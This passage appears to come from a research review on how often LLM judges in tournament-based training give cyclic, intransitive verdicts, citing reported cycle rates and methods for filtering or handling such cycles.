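Papers on training with tournaments report how well the trained models perform, but none reports how often the judge's verdicts formed cycles. Studies of AI judges outside training suggest that cycles are common enough to matter. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and found that GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. The paper excludes some triples, such as those in which one answer beats both others in the first two comparisons, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the 25% expected from random guessing. But even a 5% rate across all triples would produce nearly three cycles on average in a group of eight answers.

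How to handle cycles depends on their cause. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles in a judge's verdicts as signs of unreliable judgments and filters them out. It assumes that a true order exists and that most cycles come from random error, but acknowledges that the filter may remove valid preferences when the judge really is intransitive. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) describes intransitive preferences as common when AI judges rate answers on several criteria. Without assuming an order, it looks for a policy that does as well as possible against the opponent that is hardest for it to beat.

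Researchers who run full round-robins already have the data to count cycles, because Kendall and Babington Smith's formula needs only the win totals if there are no ties. Repeating the comparisons would help show which cycles were noise. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses a similar design outside training, asking each judge about every pair three times and counting the cycles for each document.
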